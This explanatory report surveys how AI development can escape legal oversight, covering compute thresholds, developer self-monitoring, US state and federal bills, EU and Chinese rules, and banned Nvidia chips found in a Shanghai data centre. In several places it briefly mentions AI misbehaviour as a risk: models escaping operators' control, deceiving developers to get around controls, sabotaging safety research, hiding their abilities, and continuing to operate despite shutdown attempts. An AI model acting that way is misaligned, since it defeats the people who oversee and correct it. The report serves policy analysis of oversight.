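# AI built outside legal oversight, and developers as the monitors of their own systems

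## What counts as building AI outside legal oversight

AI is built outside legal oversight when no public authority can see or check the work. Sometimes this involves breaking the law, for instance by using chips the builder had no licence to buy. Often it is legal, as when a company builds and uses a system on its own premises and no outsider has a right to inspect it. Oversight matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time, because governments and developers expect them to cause the most serious harms, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or escaping their operators' control. Few companies build them. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly ahead of other American firms and of Chinese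 firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

To enforce rules on AI development, an authority has to find projects that nobody has reported to it. If it cannot inspect a project, it has to rely on the developer's account, even though the developer has an interest in what the authority concludes.

### Training runs and how to measure them

The model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers from data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its Llama models, describes the usual sequence. Engineers convert a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training software adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. This stage, called pre-training, takes most of the computation. The developer then tunes the model to follow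 instructions and adds safety measures, a stage called post-training.

Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a single multiplication. The standard estimate, which *UberWeb* (2026) applies to a range of openly available models, needs only two quantities:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from the work that each parameter causes for each token: roughly two operations to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and roughly four more to work out how the parameter should change. Llama 3.1-405B, the largest model in Meta's paper, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so:

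6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta gives the same figure. For comparison, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. The Llama training run used about 120 times as much compute.

A "mixture-of-experts" model uses only some of its parameters on any given token, so the formula should count only those active parameters. Using the headline parameter count can overstate the training compute considerably. A developer may also keep both of the formula's inputs secret. An outsider can then estimate the compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and by the time they ran. Meta reports about 400 trillion operations per second per chip on 16,384 chips. At that rate, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 67 days. The real run would have taken longer, since Meta used half as many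 chips for part of it and lost some time to faults. Still, chip counts and dates alone can put a rough limit on what somebody could have trained.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty or ban applies (the European Union's AI Act, for example, has one at 10^25 FLOP). One advantage is that a developer knows the size of a run before starting it. Meta, for example, started with a fixed computing budget and estimated from small trial runs that its model should have about 402 billion parameters, close to the size it built. But computation is a proxy for what a model can do, which is what lawmakers care about. Two runs of equal size can produce models of quite different ability, depending on the data and methods.

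### The traces of a large run

A run of this size is hard to hide completely. Meta used up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each drawing 700 watts, for a total of more than 11 megawatts before cooling and other equipment. The chips were part of a cluster of 24,000 in a single data centre, with 7,500 storage servers. When thousands of chips paused or restarted together, the site's power draw fell or jumped by tens of megawatts, enough to strain the grid. The companies that sell the chips, supply the electricity, construct the building and finance the project all keep records.

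The people working on an AI project can also reveal it, although perhaps less reliably than it seems. Meta's training run was interrupted 466 times over 54 days, but staff had to intervene substantially only three times because software handled the rest. Meta needed a large team to design the model and the cluster, but far fewer people to keep the run going.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a Harvard researcher's proposal for monitoring AI chips, builds on the "physical and logistical footprint" of large training runs. Because of this footprint, large runs generally belong to sizeable organisations that a government can find and regulate. Shavit acknowledges that a data centre's presence reveals little about its purpose, since training a useful model and training one for crime need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Small runs can use consumer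 chips and leave almost no trace. By 2023, hundreds of thousands of specialised chips had already been sold, and governments may be unable to locate many of them. Once a run has finished, anyone holding the model's parameters can copy them without detection. A forbidden model is therefore easiest to catch during training, and the largest runs are the easiest to detect.

### Unauthorised and unsupervised development

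Unauthorised development means building an AI system in breach of a law, or without a report, permission or hardware licence that a law requires. For example, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement with the state before it develops a frontier model there, and to renew the statement every two years (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). A large developer that builds such a model without filing is engaged in unauthorised development, even if its engineers are careful.

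Unsupervised development is lawful development that no outside body has the right or the means to inspect. It can happen through internal use, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. For example, a company might keep a finished model off the market and use it to write code and run experiments for the next model. Internal use is already common. Kwon and Casper cite a 2025 statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. They add that companies often run "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request, and that an internal system may have permission to change experimental code or launch training runs. Internal systems attract none of the user complaints, press coverage and tests by independent researchers that a public product soon does.

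Laws have begun to cover developers' internal use of AI, but mostly by requiring paperwork. In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* found that governance of internal use "appears absent", even though most of the 20-odd legal texts it examined used the word "deploy" in ways that could cover it. California and New York have since passed laws that require large developers to send officials confidential quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use. Officials have no independent way to check these summaries. Both laws also call for a review before a developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word.

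The words "or the means" in the definition matter because officials can have a right to inspect without being able to use it. Kwon and Casper illustrate this with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in 2025. It would let officials demand code, training data and model parameters from developers of advanced systems, but officials would first have to know whom to ask. A company could ignore its duty under the bill for years while using a powerful system internally, and only a whistleblower or an eventual release would expose it. Such a company would be developing without authorisation, but outsiders could not tell it from a law-abiding company that keeps its work private.

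### Does anyone need permission to train a model?

As of late November 2026, no major jurisdiction appears to require a developer to get permission before training a general-purpose AI model. Permission here means approval that an authority can refuse. A reporting duty only requires the developer to inform the authority, and a public service is registered later, when a product is about to reach users.

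Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) finds that the United States has no single comprehensive federal law on developing AI. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary scheme under which developers can show the government certain models up to 30 days before wider release. The order states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing for developing or releasing models. Mandatory licensing would need a basis in an existing statute or a new act of Congress, as Just Security, an online law journal, pointed out.

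It is less clear whether releasing a model falls outside legal oversight. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. Anthropic said that the restrictions ended on 30 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls the result de facto licensing. That seems a fair description of those releases, but in each case the government acted on a model that the company had already trained. The center's follow-up, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), noted in October that the government had still not published its framework, so outsiders cannot rule out that it also covers earlier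 stages of development.

American states rely on disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's filing comes closest to a permit because it is due before development starts, but it is only a registration. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to assess and document risks, but no official approves the training run. China controls what reaches the public more firmly. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank that opposes such powers, describes a government veto over which AI products Chinese citizens can use. That description concerns public services and gives no reason to think a Chinese laboratory needs a permit to train a model, though the evidence on China is thinner than on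 the United States and the EU.

The closest thing to a licence requirement before training is a restriction on hardware. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted the sale of high-performance chips to China, so a developer there can break American rules because of the chips it uses, even where the training itself needs no approval.

Some legislators want to go much further. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, proposes pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules for reviewing models, with up to 20 years in prison for people who evade the pause. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, says the bill would in effect create a permit system in which the agency's head would decide what counts as "advanced". The bill has not become law, and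 neither have several milder federal bills on audits, incident reports and shutdown powers that Tam lists in *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the field.

### The developer as its own monitor

For now, developers do much of the monitoring of their own systems. This gives them a conflict of interest, because they gain or lose by their own verdict. An executive who has to decide whether a new model is too dangerous to finish works for a company that has already spent heavily on the model and will earn nothing from it if the answer is yes. This can do damage even if nobody lies, because doubtful cases tend to be decided in the more profitable direction, as they have been in pollution audits and aircraft certification.

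The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* (2026) cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable, and argues that such commitments weigh against any pause. The article advocates delaying the company's share offering, and its figures are second-hand, but the argument would hold even if they were much smaller. Competition adds to the pressure. Shavit observes that rivals may cut corners even if they would all prefer to test more thoroughly, because none of them can verify that the others are being equally careful.

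Developers also have a conflict of interest when they help write the rules. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which a federal judge could suspend a model only for an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The News International notes that those who drafted the bill would be subject to it. That is a reason to examine the thresholds closely, though it does not show that they are wrong. The draft would also bar developers from paying outside evaluators fees that depend on their findings, which is a sensible guard against evaluators' conflicts of interest.

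Self-monitoring would have two other weaknesses even if developers had no financial stake in the results. One is that the monitor shares the designer's assumptions. Engineers who are sure that a test environment has no route to the internet are unlikely to build an alarm for internet traffic, even if they are honest and don't care about the share price. The lack of alerts then looks like evidence that nothing is wrong. A tester who did not design the system can help by starting from different guesses about how it could fail.

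A developer that monitors itself also controls the evidence, because it chooses what to record, keep and hand over. Kwon and Casper give the example of an internal system that a company assesses in January and then retrains a little every day through February. By March the system's abilities may have changed substantially, but the company sets the criteria for which changes count and can class each daily change as too small to disclose. Even an outside auditor with a fixed fee and no prior involvement with the system would do no better if the company sent only a summary.

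Still, a strong reason to rely on the developer is that it knows the system best and has full access to it. Meta's engineers could sort 419 unexpected failures by cause, down to single cables and memory faults, and they noticed that their chips' speed varied by 1–2% over the day because of the midday heat. A visiting inspector would not have learned this quickly. The developer also has the training data and the intermediate and unrestricted versions of the model, and it can stop a run as soon as something looks wrong.

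Giving outsiders comparable access creates a real risk of leaking trade secrets or the model itself. Kwon and Casper point out that other industries have accepted this kind of risk: American nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit their trial protocols before testing begins. In both cases, the company's own experts continue their work, and outsiders can check it.

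## Laws that rely on the developer to declare a training run

Laws on large training runs usually rely on the developer to determine whether its run exceeds a compute threshold and, if so, to notify the authorities. Whether a run must be reported therefore depends on where lawmakers set the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B run used nearly four times the European Union's threshold but well under half of the 10^26 FLOP that American laws use.

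A developer with something to hide can choose not to declare a training run. The laws differ in how an authority would find out and in what the developer could lose.

### Executive Order 14110, 2023 to 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required American companies to report their largest training runs. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, more than any publicly known run at the time, and set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies developing such a model, or intending to, had to tell the federal government about their training plans, how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and the results of their safety tests.

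The order also offered a way to find developers who did not declare their runs. Anyone who acquired or held a very large computing cluster had to report its location and capacity, so officials could in principle compare the reported clusters with the declared runs. But the reporting threshold for clusters was 10^20 operations per second. An H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second at the numerical precision Meta used, so a cluster needed about 100,000 of them to reach the threshold, and Meta's had 24,000. At the 400 trillion operations per second that each of Meta's chips achieved in practice, that cluster would finish a 10^26-operation run in about 120 days. A developer could therefore have crossed the training threshold on a cluster that nobody had to report.

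Reports from cloud companies might have filled part of this gap. The order required the Commerce Department to make these companies report foreign customers who trained large models on rented chips. The department proposed such a rule in January 2024 but had not finalized it when the order ended.

The reporting duties rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Wilfully ignoring a demand under the act can bring a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be trivial for a frontier developer, though the prison term might worry its executives. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports, but President Trump revoked the executive order that imposed the duties on 20 January 2025, before the system took effect. No general federal duty to report training runs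 has replaced it.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning risk large enough to affect the EU market as a whole, once its training passes 10^25 FLOP. The total includes computation used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The act's preamble points out that developers can know this before training ends, because they set aside computing capacity well in advance. A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold, but it must still notify the Commission.

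If a developer does not declare a model, the Commission can classify it on its own initiative. A panel of independent scientists can send the Commission formal alerts, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model directly, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

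To use these powers, the Commission needs to know which company to ask. Scientists and business customers are likely to notice a model only if it is available somewhere. The act also mainly covers models that a developer places on the EU market. Its preamble excludes a model that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that trained a very large model and kept it as a research tool could plausibly argue that it had no obligations to the Commission.

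### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, but it does not require them to declare the training run. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments, but only when it releases a new model.

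Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services the confidential summaries of risk from internal use described earlier, either quarterly or on "another reasonable schedule" that they choose. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but SB 53 defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that escaped its operators' control without doing great damage would count only if it had also deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

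SB 53 gives the state no specific power to inspect a developer, so officials would probably learn of an undeclared training run from the developer's staff. Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents may report a violation or a serious danger to the attorney general, and the company may not punish them or use a contract to silence them. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates. These protections are valuable but cover few people. An engineer who keeps the chips running, for example, would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

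The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. It applies only to large developers, so a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but hardly any sales could train a frontier model and ignore its duties under SB 53 without risking this penalty.

The legislature seems to have known that outsiders would struggle to tell who is covered. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the main definitions every year. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and aim for definitions that outsiders can verify.

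### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law comes closer to requiring a declaration. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and the law gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It uses the same 10^26 threshold as California's law and, after a late amendment, the same $500 million revenue test for large developers. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

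*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement must identify the developer, and the new office can decide what else it must contain. The developer has to renew it early if the model changes owners or the information changes materially. The office could ask about planned training runs, but the statute does not obviously require it to.

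According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A company that trains a model in Texas and keeps it out of New York does not have to file. If a developer inside the state failed to register, the office would presumably have to learn of it from the press, an informant or an incident.

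The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Before the amendment, the figures were $10 million and $30 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, a less reliable source, gives a penalty of $1,000 per day for failing to file the disclosure statement. If that is right, a company that failed to file for a full year would owe $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to file.

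### China's registration of public services

China regulates AI services that reach the public, whatever the size of the model. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services have applied since August 2023 to anyone who offers generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator reads this condition broadly enough to cover ordinary chatbots. In practice, providers register before launch, and local offices test how the service answers. The administration had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

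A provider that skips registration is fairly easy to catch, since anyone can see its service and the administration publishes the names of registered providers. Officials can order it to correct the problem and suspend the service if the provider refuses. They can also demand an explanation of its training data and algorithms.

But the measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a Chinese laboratory could train a model of any size for its own use without having to register it. Officials might still know about the project through the Chinese state's other ways of following what its companies do.

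### The accusation against OpenAI

The first public accusation that a developer had broken SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's system for classifying dangerous abilities. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the framework requires safeguards for models with high cyber risk, meant to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

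OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said that the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model. It also acknowledged that it has no definitive test of long-range autonomy. It had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement.

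The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already had the world's top scores on benchmarks of autonomous work, so OpenAI could not rule out that ability in the new model. It added that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous.

The criticism of OpenAI's timing seems stronger than the claim about the model's autonomy. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI could have done this, but it instead explained its reading of the framework in a document about a particular product. Outsiders can say much less about autonomy, because the best evidence is OpenAI's own. If the case reached a court, OpenAI's good faith might not protect it. SB 53 excuses misleading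 statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework.

Nolan reported that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No finding or penalty appears to have become public since. Fortune (2026) mentioned the dispute in July, when experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misbehaving models, this time for large-scale use inside the company.

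The Midas Project could make the accusation because OpenAI had published both the framework and a report on the model. If OpenAI had kept GPT-5.3-Codex for internal use, it would not have had to publish the report, and the group would have had much less to compare with the framework. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project complains that developers also write the standards against which others grade them.

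### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July. The bill would make development unauthorised in two situations.

One is when a large developer fails to register. The bill would forbid it to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The training threshold is again 10^26 operations. A developer counts as large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The penalty for not filing is $10,000 per day. Over three years that comes to about $11 million, or roughly 1% of the minimum a large developer would have spent on AI in the same period.

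The disclosure statement covers the company's names, offices, main owners and contact details, but not the model or the training run. The Under Secretary would publish a list of the developers that have filed, so a journalist or an employee could notice a missing name. Even with a perfect list, officials would know only which companies build frontier models. They would have to find out in other ways when a run was under way and how large it was.

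A developer has 90 days to file after it first qualifies as large, so a newcomer could finish its first frontier model before the statement was due. At the speed Meta achieved, 100,000 H100 chips would complete a 10^26 run in about 29 days. The bill also covers only developers with both enough revenue and enough spending, so a laboratory that sells almost nothing would never have to register, however much it spent.

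The other situation is when a developer violates an emergency order. The Secretary of Commerce could issue one to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would have to contribute to the incident in one of several ways, such as helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision, or evading its developer's control.

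The procedure has two stages:

- A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, in which the Secretary must show adequate evidence. A decision is due within 30 days of the request.
- A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it, but only after making a new finding on the facts at that time. The developer can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington.

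Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained in substantial part on its outputs. This would stop a company from passing a forbidden model's abilities on to a successor.

These powers are much stronger than any in the state laws, and they cover internal use directly. But an order takes effect only when officials deliver it to a named developer, and it has to describe the source of the danger, so officials would need good information about the model before they could act. For the very largest developers, part of this information would come from licensed outside verifiers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic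 risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. For other companies, officials would depend mainly on reports from the developer, its auditor or members of the public. The FRONTIER Act does at least define reportable incidents more broadly than California does, since loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt.

The bill would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Commerce Department imposed its sudden export controls on two Anthropic models in June for that reason, the bill would have required it to use this procedure, which includes deadlines and a right to a hearing. The bill would also override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier models. Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois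 as examples.

The legislative tracker LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in a House committee in September. By 18 November it had 11 co-sponsors but had not become law, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

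### Reviews before release, and outright bans

The American AI Security Act would require the government to examine a model before the public can use it. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November 2026. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally release the model only after acting on the agency's recommendations, but could also release it if the government missed its deadline.

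This would amount to a conditional licence for release. Developers would still need no approval to train a model, and would need a review only before first releasing it or when deploying a substantially modified version. A developer that kept a dangerous model for internal use would apparently have no reason to contact the agency.

By contrast, a developer that declines a review under President Trump's voluntary scheme of 2 June 2026 breaks no law. The government finished the detailed framework by 1 August and showed it to selected companies. Stan (2026) reports in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* that more than 25 organisations from the left and right have asked the White House to publish it. Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing is not enough, and that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

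Other proposals would ban some kinds of development. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has been before both houses since September, would pause advanced development and set prison terms of up to 20 years. Crowell & Moring explain that it defines superintelligence by what a system can do, including whether it can accelerate AI research, get into secured systems without authorisation, and keep operating when a human tries to shut it down. This definition does not become outdated when training gets cheaper. However, nobody can be sure what a model can do before training it, and officials would depend heavily on the developer's tests afterwards. Depending on how the criteria combine, the one on accelerating AI research might also cover coding systems that companies already use.

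Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a further bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. It would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems, until a set of federal safeguards exists. Employees of AI companies could face criminal penalties for deploying unauthorised systems or disabling technical safeguards. The bill would also create an offence of "crimes against humanity" for deploying models that destroy civilian populations. As of 18 November, the bill was still at the planning stage, and Crowell & Moring knew of it from news reports.

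Personal liability might give an engineer a good reason to refuse an order to switch off a safeguard. It could also discourage people from reporting what happened if doing so meant admitting their own part in it. Informants are one of the few ways to learn about a developer that hasn't declared a training run, so a law of this kind would probably need to protect employees who report early.

None of these bills is close to passing. MeriTalk reported in October that senators had left for the election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package. Democrats will control Congress from January, but Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

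### Objections and replies

One objection is cost. The California Assembly's analysis of SB 53 listed the trade association TechNet among the groups that opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. Developers that operate nationwide also face differing rules, such as 15-day and 72-hour deadlines for reporting the same incident. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act cite these differences to argue for a single national standard.

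The objection deserves more weight for some duties than for others. Filing a company's name, owners and addresses costs almost nothing next to a billion-dollar research budget. Annual audits cost more. A review before release could be the greatest burden, because a delay of 30 or 60 days matters a great deal when competitors release new models every few weeks. The American AI Security Act limits the delay by letting the developer proceed if the government is late, but an understaffed agency could then let a dangerous model through.

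A related worry is that regulation protects large companies. They can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over more revenue, and they usually have more influence over the rules. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, replies that the Act covers only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This seems right for most start-ups, whose training runs use far fewer than 10^26 operations. It is less reassuring for a well-funded newcomer that is trying to catch up with the leaders and has just begun to earn money.

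The voluntary approach can also favour incumbents. According to the article by Stan, smaller and open-source developers were largely absent when the White House previewed its framework, so only the biggest laboratories know how the government will review their models. Publishing the framework would remove most of this advantage. Clear, public legal duties may be fairer to small companies than informal arrangements between the government and a few large ones.

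Perhaps the most serious technical objection is that compute thresholds age. Suppose that better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of ability every year. (The real rate is uncertain, and this figure is only for illustration.) The computation needed after *t* years is then:

C(t) = C(0) / 2^t

A model that needs 10^26 operations to train today would need 1.25 × 10^25 in three years. A developer could then build an equally capable model without coming under any of the American laws. The EU's lower threshold would stop covering such a model about four months later.

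The largest companies keep using more computation to train models, so a fixed threshold also covers a growing number of models that are no longer exceptional. Opponents of regulation tend to worry about this unnecessary burden, while people concerned about catastrophic risks worry more about dangerous models that fall below the threshold. Raising it would reduce the burden but increase the number of dangerous models that the law misses.

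The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to review the thresholds at least every two years and account for efficiency gains, but it allows only increases. If models trained with 10^25 operations became dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law. California's annual review can recommend a change in either direction, but the legislature would have to adopt it. The EU has the most flexible system. The Commission can amend its threshold as technology changes, and it can also classify a smaller model as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or number of users.

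A related problem is how developers count computation. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act include the original training run and later modifications such as fine-tuning, but they do not clearly include the computation behind another model whose outputs serve as training data. A developer could use a very large model's outputs to train a smaller one, which might stay below the threshold despite having many of the same abilities. The EU's count covers at least some of this computation, since it includes the generation of synthetic data.

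A threshold can still be a useful first filter, even if it measures danger poorly. It spares the great majority of companies any paperwork and lets regulators look more closely at the few models above it. This defence is strongest when regulators can also act on a model below the threshold if they have evidence that it is dangerous, as the Commission can.

A final objection, that declaration laws burden honest companies and miss the ones that hide, is largely true of the current laws, because none of them gives officials a dependable way to discover an undeclared run. But a duty to register makes failing to register an offence, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that the model was dangerous. It also gives investigators a list of companies with a lawful reason to operate a very large cluster, which helps them notice a cluster that nobody on the list operates. To use the list this way,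 officials need some independent record of where the chips are.

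## Banned Nvidia chips in a Shanghai data centre

The United States controls who may buy the most powerful AI chips, but it cannot reliably track them after the first sale. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed such chips in a large data centre in Shanghai. Its reporters found the chips by reading loan documents.

Nvidia, the American company that designs the chips, sells them in generations. Meta's H100s belong to the Hopper generation. Blackwell, the next generation, has always required an American licence to ship to China. The US government wants to limit who can train frontier models, but it has made some exceptions for older chips. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), the Trump administration approved sales of the H200, a late Hopper chip, to Chinese buyers under certain conditions, but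 the Chinese government then restricted some of the purchases.

### Loan papers and a serial number

The Straits Times published Bloomberg's account as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Huang founded Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Local media say the site, the Yangtze River Delta Project, is designed for up to 800,000 servers.

One of the firms, Shanghai Shuoyao, borrowed 96 million yuan (over $13 million) from a local bank and offered a GB300 NVL72 rack as collateral. The rack is a cabinet about two metres tall that holds 72 Blackwell chips and can weigh more than 1,500 kg. Documents submitted to Chinese regulators in November included its serial number. The reporters entered the number into a public warranty database and found the manufacturer, Gigabyte Technology of Taiwan, and a model name that matched Gigabyte's GB300 rack.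 Gigabyte declined to tell them who had bought it or when.

The other firm, Shanghai Kezhan, described a GB200 server, which also uses Blackwell chips, when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025. The lender belonged to a Shanghai government agency. Kezhan also listed 32 servers with H200 chips but gave no serial numbers for them.

The evidence for the rack is stronger because the reporters could check its serial number against a record the borrower did not write. They had only Kezhan's description of the GB200 server, and a borrower has some reason to make its collateral sound valuable.

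Bloomberg gave no installation date for either system. Kezhan's loan papers suggest that the GB200 server had been at the site for about a year before the public learned of it. The GB300 rack appeared in filings the same month as the report, but it could have arrived much earlier. It is also unclear how the rack reached China. According to one customs record, Kezhan received an $11 million shipment by air from Malaysia in May 2025. The paperwork listed the goods as "storage chassis", but they were priced at about $264,000 per unit, which is far too high for storage chassis and typical of a server with Hopper chips. The price is suspicious but does not prove what the shipment contained.

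The filings cover only hardware that the firms used as collateral, so the site may hold much more. A builder who paid in cash would have had no reason to give a lender a serial number. The Chinese lenders apparently knew that restricted hardware was in the country and accepted it as collateral, but they had no duty to tell the American authorities.

### The investigation of Megaspeed

Megaspeed, founded in 2023, became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* cites trade records, reviewed by Bloomberg, that put Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia equipment at about $4.6 billion. Shuoyao has confirmed that it provides services to Megaspeed and called the relationship "ordinary commercial cooperation". In 2024 Megaspeed used an image of the Shanghai project when describing its largest data centre to investors,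 but Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself sent Nvidia hardware there.

American authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. According to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list a month later. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List. The seven companies now need a licence to receive goods covered by US export controls, and officials will refuse applications by default.

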